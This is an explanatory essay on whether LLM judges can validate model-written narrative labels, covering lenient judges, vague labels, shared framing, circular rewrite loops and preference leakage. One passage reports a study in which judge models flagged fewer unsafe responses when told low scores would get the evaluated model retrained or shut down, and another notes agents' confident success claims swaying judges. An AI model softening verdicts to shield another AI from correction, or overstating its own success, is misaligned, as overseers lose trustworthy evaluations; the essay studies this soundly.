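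The paper also warns that models' explanations tend to look plausible even when they are wrong. If the team's judge wrote a sensible reason for each of its 40 matches, that would be weak evidence that the matches were right. This 2025 position paper doesn't measure any judge's error rate, and judges have improved since. But its argument about validity doesn't depend on how capable the models are, because a team still needs an independent way to check whether the errors have gone.

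Agreement can also come from the wrong features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple models using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that answering questions about the judge itself requires either correct labels or tests with reworded instructions. In its example, which had correct labels, the judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements, close to the strict judge's rate in the table above.

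### Could the labels simply be excellent?

The team could plausibly have scored 100% because its labels are very good. The experts in *Critical Confabulation* judged 98.3% of a model's event summaries correct. If each label had the same chance of being right, a flawless judge would agree with all 40 about half the time.

But a judge that always says yes would produce a perfect score every time, and better labels make the test less informative about the judge. If every label fits, the test contains no pairs the judge should reject, so the second half of the match-rate equation is multiplied by zero. The false match rate could be 1% or 100% without changing the result.

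The reply therefore needs other support, such as an expert check of the labels or a test in which the judge rejects wrong pairs. A team may have good reasons for confidence before it runs the matching check. If it was already 90% sure that it had the good labels rather than the poor ones, a perfect score from the judge that accepts 95% of wrong pairs would make it about 96% sure. The team may well be right, but nearly all of its confidence would come from what it knew before the test.

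## Do model judges reject wrong matches?

There is no published false match rate for narrative labels, so the best evidence comes from related tasks, where model judges have accepted from about 3% to more than 80% of wrong items. Older or smaller models had the highest rates, and studies published in 2026 reported the lowest.

### Feedback on faulty programs

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from a study of feedback on students' programs. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 366 incorrect Python programs submitted by high-school students. Each of 14 language models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Invalid feedback included wrong corrections and comments about code that wasn't in the program. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, which let the researchers count each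 judge's errors.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their equivalent of a false match rate was above 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

This problem was hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would have been about 92.5% accurate. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would have been more useful but slightly less accurate, at 90.7%.

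The shortage of invalid feedback also limited how far a lenient judge could inflate the results. Judges usually overestimated the share of valid feedback, but the largest error was an underestimate. The experts found 92.8% of one model's feedback valid, while one judge put the share at 75.2%.

### Votes, vetoes and human labels

A majority vote among the judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Voting works when each judge is right more often than not, but most of these judges were usually wrong about invalid feedback.

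The judges also tended to miss the same errors. If each had independently missed three quarters of the invalid items, about 2% of those items would have got past all 14 ($0.75^{14}$). In fact, more than a quarter did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that the number of judges matters less than how much their errors overlap.

Jain and colleagues got better results from a minority veto, which marked feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. The veto raised the true negative rate to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. The largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback fell from 4.8 percentage points with majority voting to 2.8. But they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and no veto can catch an error that every judge misses.

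Their most accurate method was a regression that estimates how lenient each judge is and corrects for it, using the same equation as the match rate in the previous section. Fourteen judges rating feedback from 14 models produce 196 acceptance rates. The regression fits 42 numbers to these rates: the share of each model's feedback that is valid, plus a true positive rate and a true negative rate for each judge.

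Without human labels, the regression couldn't separate the effect of good feedback from that of lenient judges, and its largest error was 15.8 points. With human labels for one model's feedback, it matched the veto, and with labels for five models, its largest error fell to 1.2 points. Labelling the extra models' feedback took about 200 hours. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model's feedback, which might not hold if the judge favours text from its own model family.

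*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set in a different way, to adjust the score that a system needs to pass. For the matching check, the adjusted pass mark would be

$$\text{required match rate} = \text{false match rate} + (\text{true positive rate} - \text{false match rate}) \times \text{target fit rate}$$

Suppose the invented team wants to show that at least 90% of its labels fit, and its judge is known to accept 96% of right pairs and 30% of wrong ones. The team then needs a match rate of at least 89.4%. A score of 40 out of 40 is enough, because it puts the lower bound on the match rate at about 93%. If the judge instead accepts every right pair and 95% of wrong ones, the required rate rises to 99.5%, which 40 pairs are too few to establish.

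### Shifts in news narratives

The *Narrative Shift Detection* study is closer to the team's task, because the model had to interpret news. The researchers used almost 800,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2009 to 2023. For each change in coverage, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, five articles and lists of the topic's main words before and after the change. The model called 60 of the 68 changes narrative shifts, while the experts found only 37.

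In *Narrative Shift Detection*, Llama was right in 39 of the 68 cases (57.35%). Always answering "shift" would have been right in 54%. The paper's figures imply that Llama accepted 34 of the 37 real shifts (92%) and 26 of the 31 changes that were only in content (84%), so it was almost as likely to report a shift when there wasn't one as when there was. The 84% figure comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 93%.

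This happened even though the prompt set a fairly strict standard. It defined a narrative as having a setting, characters, a plot and usually a moral, and stated that without a moral there was no narrative. But before the true-or-false question, it also included the question "How did the narrative shift?" and openings for sentences describing the narrative before and after, so Llama had already described a shift when it gave its verdict.

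The researchers suggest that the model gave too much weight to satisfying the prompt. This is plausible, but they didn't remove the leading question to test it. A small model might also have misapplied the definition under any prompt.

### Why judges accept too much

The best-tested cause of leniency is the set of examples in the judge's prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B compare answers about videos with reference answers. Two people labelled 200 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another model settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 56.5% of these answers were accepted. The researchers then changed the four worked examples in the prompt and kept the answers the same. The percentages below come from their published counts.

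| Verdicts in the four examples | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58% | 38% | 27% |
| Two yes, two no (first set) | 55.5% | 46% | 37% |
| Two yes, two no (second set) | 55% | 38% | 32% |
| Three yes, one no | 86% | 76% | 6% |

The judge became far more lenient when most of the examples had the answer "yes", but it was no stricter than with the balanced sets when most had the answer "no". A second set of videos gave a similar result. The set with three "yes" examples also contained a different mix of questions, which could explain part of the increase in leniency, but tests with a single example pointed in the same direction. Jain and colleagues' prompt also included a worked example, in which the first piece of feedback is judged "valid". They didn't test whether this made their judges more lenient.

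Even with balanced examples, the judge in the video study accepted at least 38% of wrong answers. One reason may be that its prompt offered three categories (direct match, indirect context and different context) and the researchers counted the first two as yes. A team that counts "partly related" as a match would make the same choice.

Leading questions are another likely cause. For example, "How does this label relate to the event?" assumes that the two are related. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose wording favours either the right answer or a wrong one, treats the problem as a model reasoning from a false assumption. However, it covers question answering rather than judging.

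A false hint can also make a judge too strict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but failed the agent anyway because a supposed expert had flagged a problem. Telling a judge that a label has passed an earlier check might make it too lenient.

The answers a prompt allows also matter. If a prompt lists 40 events and asks which one a label describes, without offering "none", the judge will assign an event to every label. A yes-or-no prompt lets the judge reject a match but not report that a label is too vague to assess. None of the studies here measures how much difference a "none" or "can't tell" option makes. The narrative-shift prompt let Llama answer "false", so the lack of an option to reject can't explain that result.

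A judge may also accept by default, saying yes unless it notices a clear contradiction. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers, and linked this to a "default accept" bias. These errors fit that bias but don't prove it, because a judge that checks answers badly could also accept wrong ones.

A related possibility is that the judge reads too charitably, accepting any plausible connection as a match. If the invented team's flood label were paired with a report on water shortages, the judge could wrongly match them on the plausible ground that both concern public anger at a water company. The narrative-shift researchers describe Llama as stretching their definition in much this way, although no study here separates charitable reading from the other causes.

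The final suggestion is that training models to be helpful makes them too agreeable. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that some early chatbots often agreed with both of two opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". But Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no", whether or not "no" meant agreeing. A general preference for "yes" is therefore a weak explanation, and neither study tested whether training was the cause.

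Judges can also become more lenient when the prompt says what depends on their verdicts. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models as judges of whether AI responses were safe. When the prompt warned that low scores would lead to the responding model being retrained or shut down, the share of responses flagged as unsafe fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, was in one judge's verdicts on subtly harmful responses, when the prompt said that high scores would lead to wide deployment. The study didn't test leading commercial models. Even so, a prompt for matching narratives to events doesn't need to mention what the team hopes to publish.

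### Newer judges and easier comparisons

Jain and colleagues' figures probably don't apply directly to narrative matching. Their judges had to work out what was wrong with a program and whether the feedback would fix it. A judge of narrative labels can compare the label with an event description, which should make obvious errors easier to catch. The models Jain and colleagues used also date from 2025 or earlier.

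Model judges can be quite strict when they have a reference text. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge compared legal answers with official ones. The paper's results imply that the judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered right. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A strict check needs to reject vague labels, and a judge like this might reject "People are losing faith in public services" as a label for the reservoir failure.

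The ten newer judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also had reference answers and were 96.5% accurate. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of their errors were still false acceptances, or about 330 out of 12,000 verdicts. The most detailed prompt reduced false acceptances to about 249 but raised false rejections from about 76 to 226. This increased the total number of errors, although a team worried about a suspiciously perfect score might reasonably accept that.

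These figures probably understate shared errors. When at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on an answer, the researchers treated it as correct, so they would have missed any error that nearly every set-up made. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that such errors can be common.

Better prompts seem to help strong judges most. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tested whether judges could reject bad edits to charts. Adding four examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's rejection rate from 64.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5.2's from 69.6% to 82.5%. The three weaker judges improved by less than five points or not at all. A team should therefore include examples, and enough of them should show rejections.

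Human-labelled tests of AI agents operating computers give the clearest comparison between older and newer judges. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models whether each of 1,019 attempts at computer tasks had succeeded. GPT-4o, one of Jain and colleagues' judges, accepted 31% of the failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% and GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, so judges have improved. On a harder set, drawn mostly from cases where the human annotators had disagreed, Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted 30% of the failed attempts, GPT-5.5 accepted 32% and GPT-4o accepted 83%.

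The judges relied heavily on the agents' own accounts of what they had done. Removing those accounts changed 22.7% of the verdicts, compared with 5–7% for changes to the screenshots. An agent that confidently claimed success could therefore mislead a judge. A confidently worded narrative label might also mislead one, but this study didn't test that.

Leniency depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was fairly strict in Sun and colleagues' test, rejecting 19% of successful attempts and accepting 13% of failed ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the same model erred toward acceptance, accepting 10.4% of absent points and rejecting only 0.1% of present ones. Many of the absent points had been replaced by a different claim on the same subject. On an earlier, easier version of that test, judges from the same model family made almost no errors.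 Success on obviously wrong items, such as Keith's scrambled narratives, is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will handle nearly right ones.

The 30% false acceptance rate on Sun and colleagues' harder cases gives a rough idea of how many wrong labels a strong judge could miss. Suppose two of the 40 invented labels were wrong and the judge's errors were independent. A judge with that rate would accept both 9% of the time, and one that accepted 80% of wrong pairs would accept both 64% of the time. A lenient judge can therefore miss a few bad labels, but is much less likely to miss 20, as the earlier table of false match rates implies. Missing that many would probably require nearly every wrong pair to look right, for example because the labels were vague enough to fit almost any event.

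## Does shared framing make almost anything match?

A vague label can match an event without the judge making any mistake. Under the loose criterion, "People are losing faith in public services" fits the reservoir failure and many other events. A stricter judge applying the same criterion would give the same answers, so this is a different problem from leniency.

One way to measure how informative a correct match is would be to count the events that the label fits. If a label fits $k$ of $N$ candidate events, matching it with the right one provides

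$$\log_2 \frac{N}{k}$$

bits of information, where each bit halves the number of events the label could be about. Among the invented team's 40 events, a label that fits only the reservoir failure provides 5.3 bits. A label that fits 20 of the events provides 1 bit, and a label that fits all 40 provides none. The match rate could be 100% in all three cases.

Shared framing is anything the label, the event description and the judge have in common that makes a pair seem to match, whether or not the label is specific to the event. It can come from overly general labels, a template that shaped both texts, or what the model knew about the event before reading any posts.

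### Labels that fit many events

Bertram Forer demonstrated the human version of this problem in a classroom experiment, described in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, gave each a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book. The students gave the sketch an average of 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics, and only five rated it below 4. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

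All but one of the students accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which is probably true of nearly everyone. Forer considered such confirmation useless because a test of the method needs predictions that distinguish one person from another. He also concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than ratings of individual statements. The most critical student accepted only five statements but still gave the personality test 4 out of 5. This is a reason to ask a model judge about the actor, place and cause separately instead of for a single verdict. The comparison is limited because the students were judging flattering and unflattering claims about themselves, which a model judge isn't.

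Language models sometimes write labels that are just as general. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) compared four tools for exploring collections of documents. One of them, TopicGPT, uses a language model to propose and merge topics. It found 73 topics in a collection of summaries of bills from the US Congress, but only four in 2,000 summaries of science fiction stories that a language model had written around 16 themes. The four were science and technology in general and, within that, non-human minds, communication between species, and moral questions. A judge could correctly match these topics with a large share of the stories and learn very little about any of them.

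The poor result was partly due to the tool. LLooM, which also relies on a language model, produced 269 topics from the same stories, and Li and colleagues attribute TopicGPT's result to its inflexible prompts. The material also mattered. In a version where people could approve or change each suggested topic, they approved 93% of the suggestions for the bills but only 62% for the stories. The study used models from the GPT-4 era, so current ones may do better.

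A more recent model still wrote some very general labels. *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, to write narrative labels for several collections of disinformation. The prompt required claims that a reader could agree or disagree with, and ruled out neutral topic labels. One collection held 1,892 news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine. From one of these articles, the model wrote the label that limiting warming to 1.7°C was more realistic than limiting it to 1.5°C. From 328 others, it wrote only that there are "conflicting perspectives regarding the validity, cause, and controllability of global climate change". This fits the pattern that broad groups tend to get broad labels.

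Piper and Wu found that models' topic labels for news were often more specific than a student's, so a model's labels aren't always general. The invented team's labels would probably be specific for a week dominated by one disaster and much vaguer for a group of posts that complained about several things.

### The same template on both sides

A label and an event description can also look alike because the same instructions shaped both. Suppose the invented team tells its model to write everything in the form "group blames institution for harm". The flood label already has that form, and a description of an unrelated bus strike might become "Commuters blame the transport authority for cancelled services". The two texts share a structure and a theme, public anger at a service provider, so a judge using a loose criterion could reasonably accept them as a match. If a journalist had described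 the strike as "Drivers walked out on Tuesday over pay", the resemblance would mostly disappear.

Real pipelines do adapt their labels to the texts used for comparison. DiNaM's 15-word limit came from its reference narratives. Upravitelev and colleagues chose a labelling prompt partly because its output was closer in style to expert taxonomies, which are organised lists of known narratives. DiNaM's prompt had sometimes produced labels phrased as advice, such as advice to use supplements and detoxes to treat COVID-19. The new prompt turned this into a claim that alternative medicines are effective treatments. The change was reasonable because a difference in format can hide a real match.

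It's unclear whether the change in style raised the scores. DiNaM's original prompt did better than the new one on two measures of embedding similarity in six of seven datasets, but the new prompt did better on a measure of whether different reference narratives had different closest labels. The two set-ups also produced different numbers of labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. It doesn't support the idea that a common format is enough to produce near-perfect scores, although a model judge might respond to format differently from an embedding measure.

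### What the model already knew

A model can also fill in details of an event from its training data. Suppose the invented posts complained only that "they knew about the wall". A model trained on news of the reservoir failure could still write a label naming the water company and the flood. If the same model also wrote the event description, both texts would draw on that news. They would correctly match, but this would be poor evidence that the pipeline can identify an event from posts.

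Li and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 for likely topics in each of their collections without showing it any documents. For the bills, it listed 20 topics, including agriculture, health care and veterans' affairs, and nearly all of them resembled topics that people had assigned. For the science fiction stories, the paper gives the number of relevant topics as zero in one passage and two in another. Anyone who follows Congress could have guessed most of the list for the bills, so GPT-4 didn't need to have memorised any of them. But a pipeline that read all the bills and produced the same topics would have got a nearly perfect score, even though GPT-4 could list those topics without reading the bills.

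This problem should be worst for events covered heavily in models' training data. Upravitelev and colleagues give COVID-19 as the clearest case. Text from after 2020 may describe which narratives spread and how they developed, so a model trained on it can appear to detect an emerging narrative when it is using hindsight. The researchers used the same model in all their language-model pipelines, so hindsight doesn't explain the main differences between those pipelines, but it isn't removed either. They suggest a stronger test with models whose training data ends before the events. The invented team would avoid the problem if its posts were newer than its model's training data and the model couldn't search the web.

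People use background knowledge too. One pipeline that Upravitelev and colleagues tested produced 392 labels from the news collection, 149 of them based on a single claim. Two human annotators, who weren't told how often the claims occurred, accepted many of these labels as recognisable disinformation narratives. The researchers think the annotators knew similar narratives from the news, but acknowledge that the labels may simply have sounded plausible. A human check has the same weakness as a model's if the raters ask only whether a label sounds like something people were saying at the time.

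### A 99.6% match rate on a simulated forum

This matters for the closest published result to the invented team's, a near-perfect score from a simulation of Voat. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* simulated a month of activity on Voat's technology forum 30 times, with a language model writing the posts of several hundred artificial users. Software found an average of about 24 topics in each run's threads and 140 in a sample of 10,000 real threads. It represented each topic by the average embedding of up to 200 of its threads, and compared topics by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A simulated topic counted as matched if its similarity to any real topic was at least 0.50, and 99.6% of simulated topics met that threshold.

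The simulation's setup made a match much more likely. Its users could share articles from a list of 1,000 links taken from the same forum, and each had between two and five interests from a catalogue of ten technology subjects, such as artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and electric vehicles. The researchers point out that the matched themes closely mirror this catalogue. They intended the links to keep the discussion on technology, which is sensible for a simulation, but it means that only a badly flawed simulation would have strayed from the subject.

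The cut-off was fairly low. The researchers checked it against pairs of sentences that people had scored for similarity, and pairs between 0.5 and 0.6 typically "share some details but are not equivalent". The average best match scored higher, at 0.687, where sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in important information.

Some of the matches look doubtful. In the full list for one run, a simulated topic whose top words included "voting", "voters" and "ranked-choice" matched a real topic about layoffs in Silicon Valley with a similarity of 0.69. A simulated topic about open-source software matched a real one on the same subject with only a slightly higher similarity, 0.70. The voting match may be better than it looks, because a few top words can misrepresent what a topic contains. But a similarity of about 0.7 could reflect the forum's general subject and style as much as a particular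 topic.

The match rate also barely changed when the simulation changed substantially. In shorter, 10-day tests, giving the users neutral personas cut the average toxicity of their posts by 47%, and another change increased the number of topics by 75%. The match rate stayed between about 95% and 100% in every variant for which it was reported, so it would be little help in choosing between these simulations.

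The paper reports no comparison with an unrelated forum. If 90% of the simulated topics had also matched one of 140 topics from a cooking forum, the 99.6% score would mean very little. If only 10% had, the score would be good evidence that the simulation produced discussion of technology, although the links and interests would still explain much of that result.

### The effect of many candidates

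The 140 real topics gave each simulated topic 140 chances to match, far more than the 40 in the earlier example of a label compared with every event description. Even if a wrong candidate passes the cut-off only 3% of the time, with independent errors, the chance that a simulated topic with no real counterpart matches at least one candidate is

$$1 - 0.97^{140} \approx 0.986$$

or about 98.6%. In a run with 24 such topics, all of them would match about 71% of the time. To keep the chance of an accidental match for each topic down to 5%, a wrong candidate could pass only about 0.04% of the time, or once in every 2,700 comparisons.

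The 3% is an assumption, because the Voat study doesn't measure how often wrong candidates pass. The errors also wouldn't be independent, since many of the real topics overlap. If the 140 topics were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the chance of an accidental match would fall to 46%, which is still much too high for a match to be strong evidence by itself.

Producing more labels has a similar effect. Upravitelev and colleagues compared the labels for their news collection with 74 expert narratives by finding the best one-to-one pairing between them. With 332 labels, the average similarity of the pairs was 0.645. When they changed the clustering settings to produce 4,069 labels, it rose to 0.690, although the shares of labels about Ukraine and climate change stayed broadly similar. Some of the narrower labels may have been closer to the expert narratives. But once there are more labels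 than narratives, adding labels cannot lower this score, however bad the new ones are.

Their study also contains something close to the baseline that the Voat study lacks. A simple program without a language model used a tool designed for English to extract subject-verb-object phrases from the news articles in five languages. It produced 182 labels, and Gemma 4 later classified 86.8% of them as noise. Their average similarity to the expert narratives was nevertheless 0.553, in the middle of the 0.516 to 0.577 range for the language-model pipelines. Only about 24 of the labels weren't noise, so at least 50 of the 74 pairs must have included a noise label.

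This shows that mostly meaningless labels can get a seemingly reasonable similarity score. It doesn't prove that Voat's cut-off of 0.50 would accept noise, because scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable. A capable model judge would probably reject most of these phrases, which is one advantage it has over an embedding cut-off.

### When model judges match more than people do

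Upravitelev and colleagues also tested model judges on a task much like the invented team's, but the judges compared labels with known narratives instead of events. The labels came from two pipelines, one based on clustering and the other on a graph of related claims. Each pipeline had processed both the news collection and a set of social media adverts that obstruct climate action, giving four runs of 186 to 392 labels each.

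Two annotators first decided whether each label could work as a disinformation narrative. If so, they chose a matching narrative from a list of four or answered that none fitted. Software had picked the four most similar narratives from the taxonomies, which contained 244 for the news collection. Under the annotators' instructions, a match required the two texts to take the same stance, not just share a topic, and a false match was worse than a missed one.

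The researchers then gave the task to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model answered as four different personas, such as a fact-checker and a political scientist. The table gives the share of all labels that each annotator or model matched with a known narrative. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published results, are the share among only the labels that the annotator or model had accepted as disinformation narratives.

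| Run | Annotator A | Annotator B | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts, clustering | 51.6% (78%) | 51.6% (89%) | 64.0% (91%) | 57.5% (94%) |
| Adverts, graph | 39.7% (68%) | 33.6% (65%) | 53.0% (85%) | 51.8% (96%) |
| News, clustering | 33.3% (50%) | 22.9% (43%) | 42.3% (54%) | 59.1% (79%) |
| News, graph | 31.1% (57%) | 21.4% (53%) | 40.0% (59%) | 53.4% (83%) |

Both models matched more labels than either annotator in every run. For the news articles, Gemma's extra matches came mostly from accepting more labels as disinformation. It matched the labels it accepted only slightly more often than the annotators matched theirs. In every run, Qwen matched at least 79% of the labels it accepted, so it may have tended to settle for the closest of the four options. Gemma had also written the labels, but Qwen matched more of the news labels than Gemma did, so a preference for its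 own text can't fully explain the models' extra matches.

Even so, the two models' match rates were only between 40% and 64% when they had strict instructions and the option to answer "none". This is evidence against the strongest version of the suspicion, that shared framing makes a model judge accept almost any pair. A score of 100% on this task would also have required something like a looser criterion or much better labels.

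The models also agreed with each other more than with people. The two persona sets' majority verdicts on whether a label was a disinformation narrative agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.83, but with the human majority at only 0.53 to 0.64. These figures don't cover the matching itself, but they show that agreement from a second model, even one from a different company, is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both models can differ from human judgement in the same way.

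The models were compared with the human majority, and with two annotators a majority exists only when both give the same answer. The comparison therefore left out the labels on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. So although the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.50 to 0.58 on this question, that doesn't show that the models perform as well as people.

The models often missed cases where no narrative fitted. In the graph run on the news articles, at least one annotator marked 76 labels as relevant to the collection's topics but not matching any of the four narratives. For 35 of these, none of the eight model personas gave that answer. However, both annotators gave it for only 22 of the 76, so the human judgments are not a firm standard either.

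Both annotators were co-authors of the paper. The researchers warn that the annotators' familiarity with the project may have made them too willing to accept its labels, which would have raised the human match rates and made the gap look smaller than it was. The annotators might also have applied the strict rules more rigorously than others would. The study had no independent set of correct answers, so it shows that the models matched more labels than these two people did, but not how many of the extra matches were wrong.

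### Shared framing or shared understanding

Someone who trusts the judges could reply that shared framing often reflects a shared understanding of the event. Two historians writing separately about the same revolution will use many of the same names and concepts. Likewise, a good label and a good description of the reservoir failure should both involve a water company, a flood and a grievance. Readers also need background knowledge to connect "they knew about the wall" with postponed repairs. On this view, Gemma and Qwen might have agreed so often because they recognised reworded narratives that the annotators missed.

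This is a reasonable reply, and the models' agreement with each other is consistent with it. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. A judge that relies on the facts of the event should give the same verdict when someone who hasn't seen the labels rewrites the description in a different style. It should change its verdict when the description keeps its style but concerns a different company, place or cause. A judge that relies on framing would do the opposite. The second test requires deliberately mismatched pairs, but the team could run the first immediately by replacing its model-written descriptions with newspaper summaries.

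The team could measure the effect of background knowledge by adapting the test that Li and colleagues gave GPT-4. They would tell the model only the country and the week, have it write 40 labels without seeing any posts, and run the same matching check. If 36 of those labels matched, reading a year of posts would have added only 10 percentage points to the score. If only four matched, the model's prior knowledge could not explain the original 40 matches out of 40, which would be good evidence that the labels depended on the posts.

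## Does the procedure guarantee its own result?

A lenient judge or a vague label can inflate a match rate, but neither makes a score of 100% inevitable. Circular validation nearly does, because the favourable result of the check depends on the thing being checked.

The procedure can guarantee its own result in four ways. The same model may write and judge the labels, or one model may write them and a closely related model judge them. The team may rewrite rejected labels until the judge accepts them, or adjust the event descriptions or categories until every label fits. Using the same or related models can bias the score, though researchers still dispute by how much. Changing the labels, descriptions or categories is more serious, because the process may not end until the score is perfect.

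### Rewriting labels until the judge approves

*NTLRAG* shows how a rewriting loop works. The pipeline labelled topics in more than 6.7 million tweets about three mass shootings in the United States. For each topic, it used keywords to retrieve tweets and news articles. Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, read the tweets and filled in four fields: an actor, an action, an event and a one-sentence description.

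The same model then checked each narrative against the tweets and the news. A narrative with a missing field failed. The model was instructed to treat any other narrative as approved by default, and to reject it only if it contradicted the texts or contained facts that weren't in them. It was also instructed not to penalise narratives that were "vague but not contradictory". If a narrative failed, the model wrote a new one from the same tweets with the same writing instructions, up to 100 times.

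In one example, the first narrative described an attack with an AR-15-style rifle at an "office building". The model rejected it, partly because the texts mentioned neither an office building nor the action "attacked". The second narrative correctly placed the attack at Santa Fe High School and listed the weapons as a shotgun and a pistol. Its action was still "attacked", but this time the model approved it. The actor was "user", a default the prompt always allowed, so the fields literally mean that a social media user attacked the school.

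The loop fixed a real error here, but final approval is weak evidence of quality because each label gets so many chances to pass. In the table below, half of all drafts fit, the judge accepts every draft that fits, and each rewrite is independent of the last.

| Wrong drafts accepted | First drafts approved | Labels approved by the end | Approved labels that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | about 100% | 91% |
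| 50% | 75% | about 100% | 67% |
| 95% | 97.5% | about 100% | 51% |

The last column comes from dividing the share of drafts that fit and pass by the share of all drafts that pass:

$$\frac{\text{fit rate} \times \text{true positive rate}}{(\text{fit rate} \times \text{true positive rate}) + ((1 - \text{fit rate}) \times \text{false match rate})}$$

The loop raises the share of labels that fit from 50% to 91% with a strict judge, so rewriting can be worthwhile, but it achieves almost nothing with a very lenient one. The final approval rate is about 100% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

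The loop is least informative for a topic that the model can't label correctly. Even if the judge accepts only 3% of wrong drafts, the chance that at least one of 101 drafts passes is $1 - 0.97^{101}$, or about 95%. The true figure would be lower because real rewrites resemble one another, so a judge that rejects one may well reject the next. A team that uses such a loop should at least report how many first drafts passed, which *NTLRAG* doesn't do.

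*NTLRAG* acknowledges that the loop can produce low-quality narratives, and it doesn't use the approval rate as evidence. It bases its claims on a study in which 16 people rated the usefulness of 50 narratives and the matching keyword lists on a scale from 1 to 3. The narratives averaged 2.467 and the keyword lists 1.61. In about 95% of cases, a rater scored the narrative at least as high as the keywords.

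Agreement between the raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.38 to 0.40 for the narratives in each dataset (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Individual disagreements should largely average out over 800 ratings, so the gap of almost 0.9 points is probably real. However, keyword lists are a weak baseline, because almost any readable sentence would be clearer than a list like the one that began "resumes tour resume resuming marred".

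The study therefore supports the claim that the narratives are more useful than keywords, but it didn't test whether each narrative identifies a particular event. One of the final narratives was "The user is criticizing a person for lying", which would fit almost any political event. Validation would be circular if another team took labels from a loop like this and reported that the loop's judge had approved all of them.

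### Adjusting the reference until it fits

A team can also get a perfect score by changing what it compares the labels with. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graph* (Jiménez-Villén, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built a set of categories for world events that might affect companies. They took 354 events from Wikipedia's timeline of the twenty-first century. GPT-4.1 assigned each event to a category, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each assignment from 0 to 1 and gave a short reason. When the ratings revealed a misclassification, the researchers reorganised the categories by hand or added new ones. They continued until the categories covered every event.

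The procedure stopped only when coverage was complete, so the complete coverage is not a finding. This is a sensible way to build a set of categories, and the researchers don't present the coverage as a measure of accuracy. They could have tested how well the categories work on new events by building them from 300 events and applying them to the other 54. The list of events is a much more independent reference than the categories, because Wikipedia's editors wrote it for another purpose.

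The invented team could make the same kind of adjustment without noticing. Suppose a label about a bus strike doesn't match the news from the week in which its posts peaked. A researcher finds a strike in the previous week's news and replaces the event description. This may be a valid correction, since people often keep posting after an event is over. But if the team looks for alternatives only when the judge answers "no", its corrections can only raise the score. The team would need to search the same way for pairs the judge accepted, since some of those may be matched with the wrong week too.

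### Related models on both sides

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour text from models related to them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the copies' answers to new questions.

The study's leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate with the judge it learned from exceeds its average across the two judges. For copies of Mistral 7B trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers, the score was 23.6%. At that score, a copy with an average win rate of 50% would get about 62% from the judge it learned from and 38% from the other. The effect was weaker when the judge and the model that wrote the training answers were less closely related.

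| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

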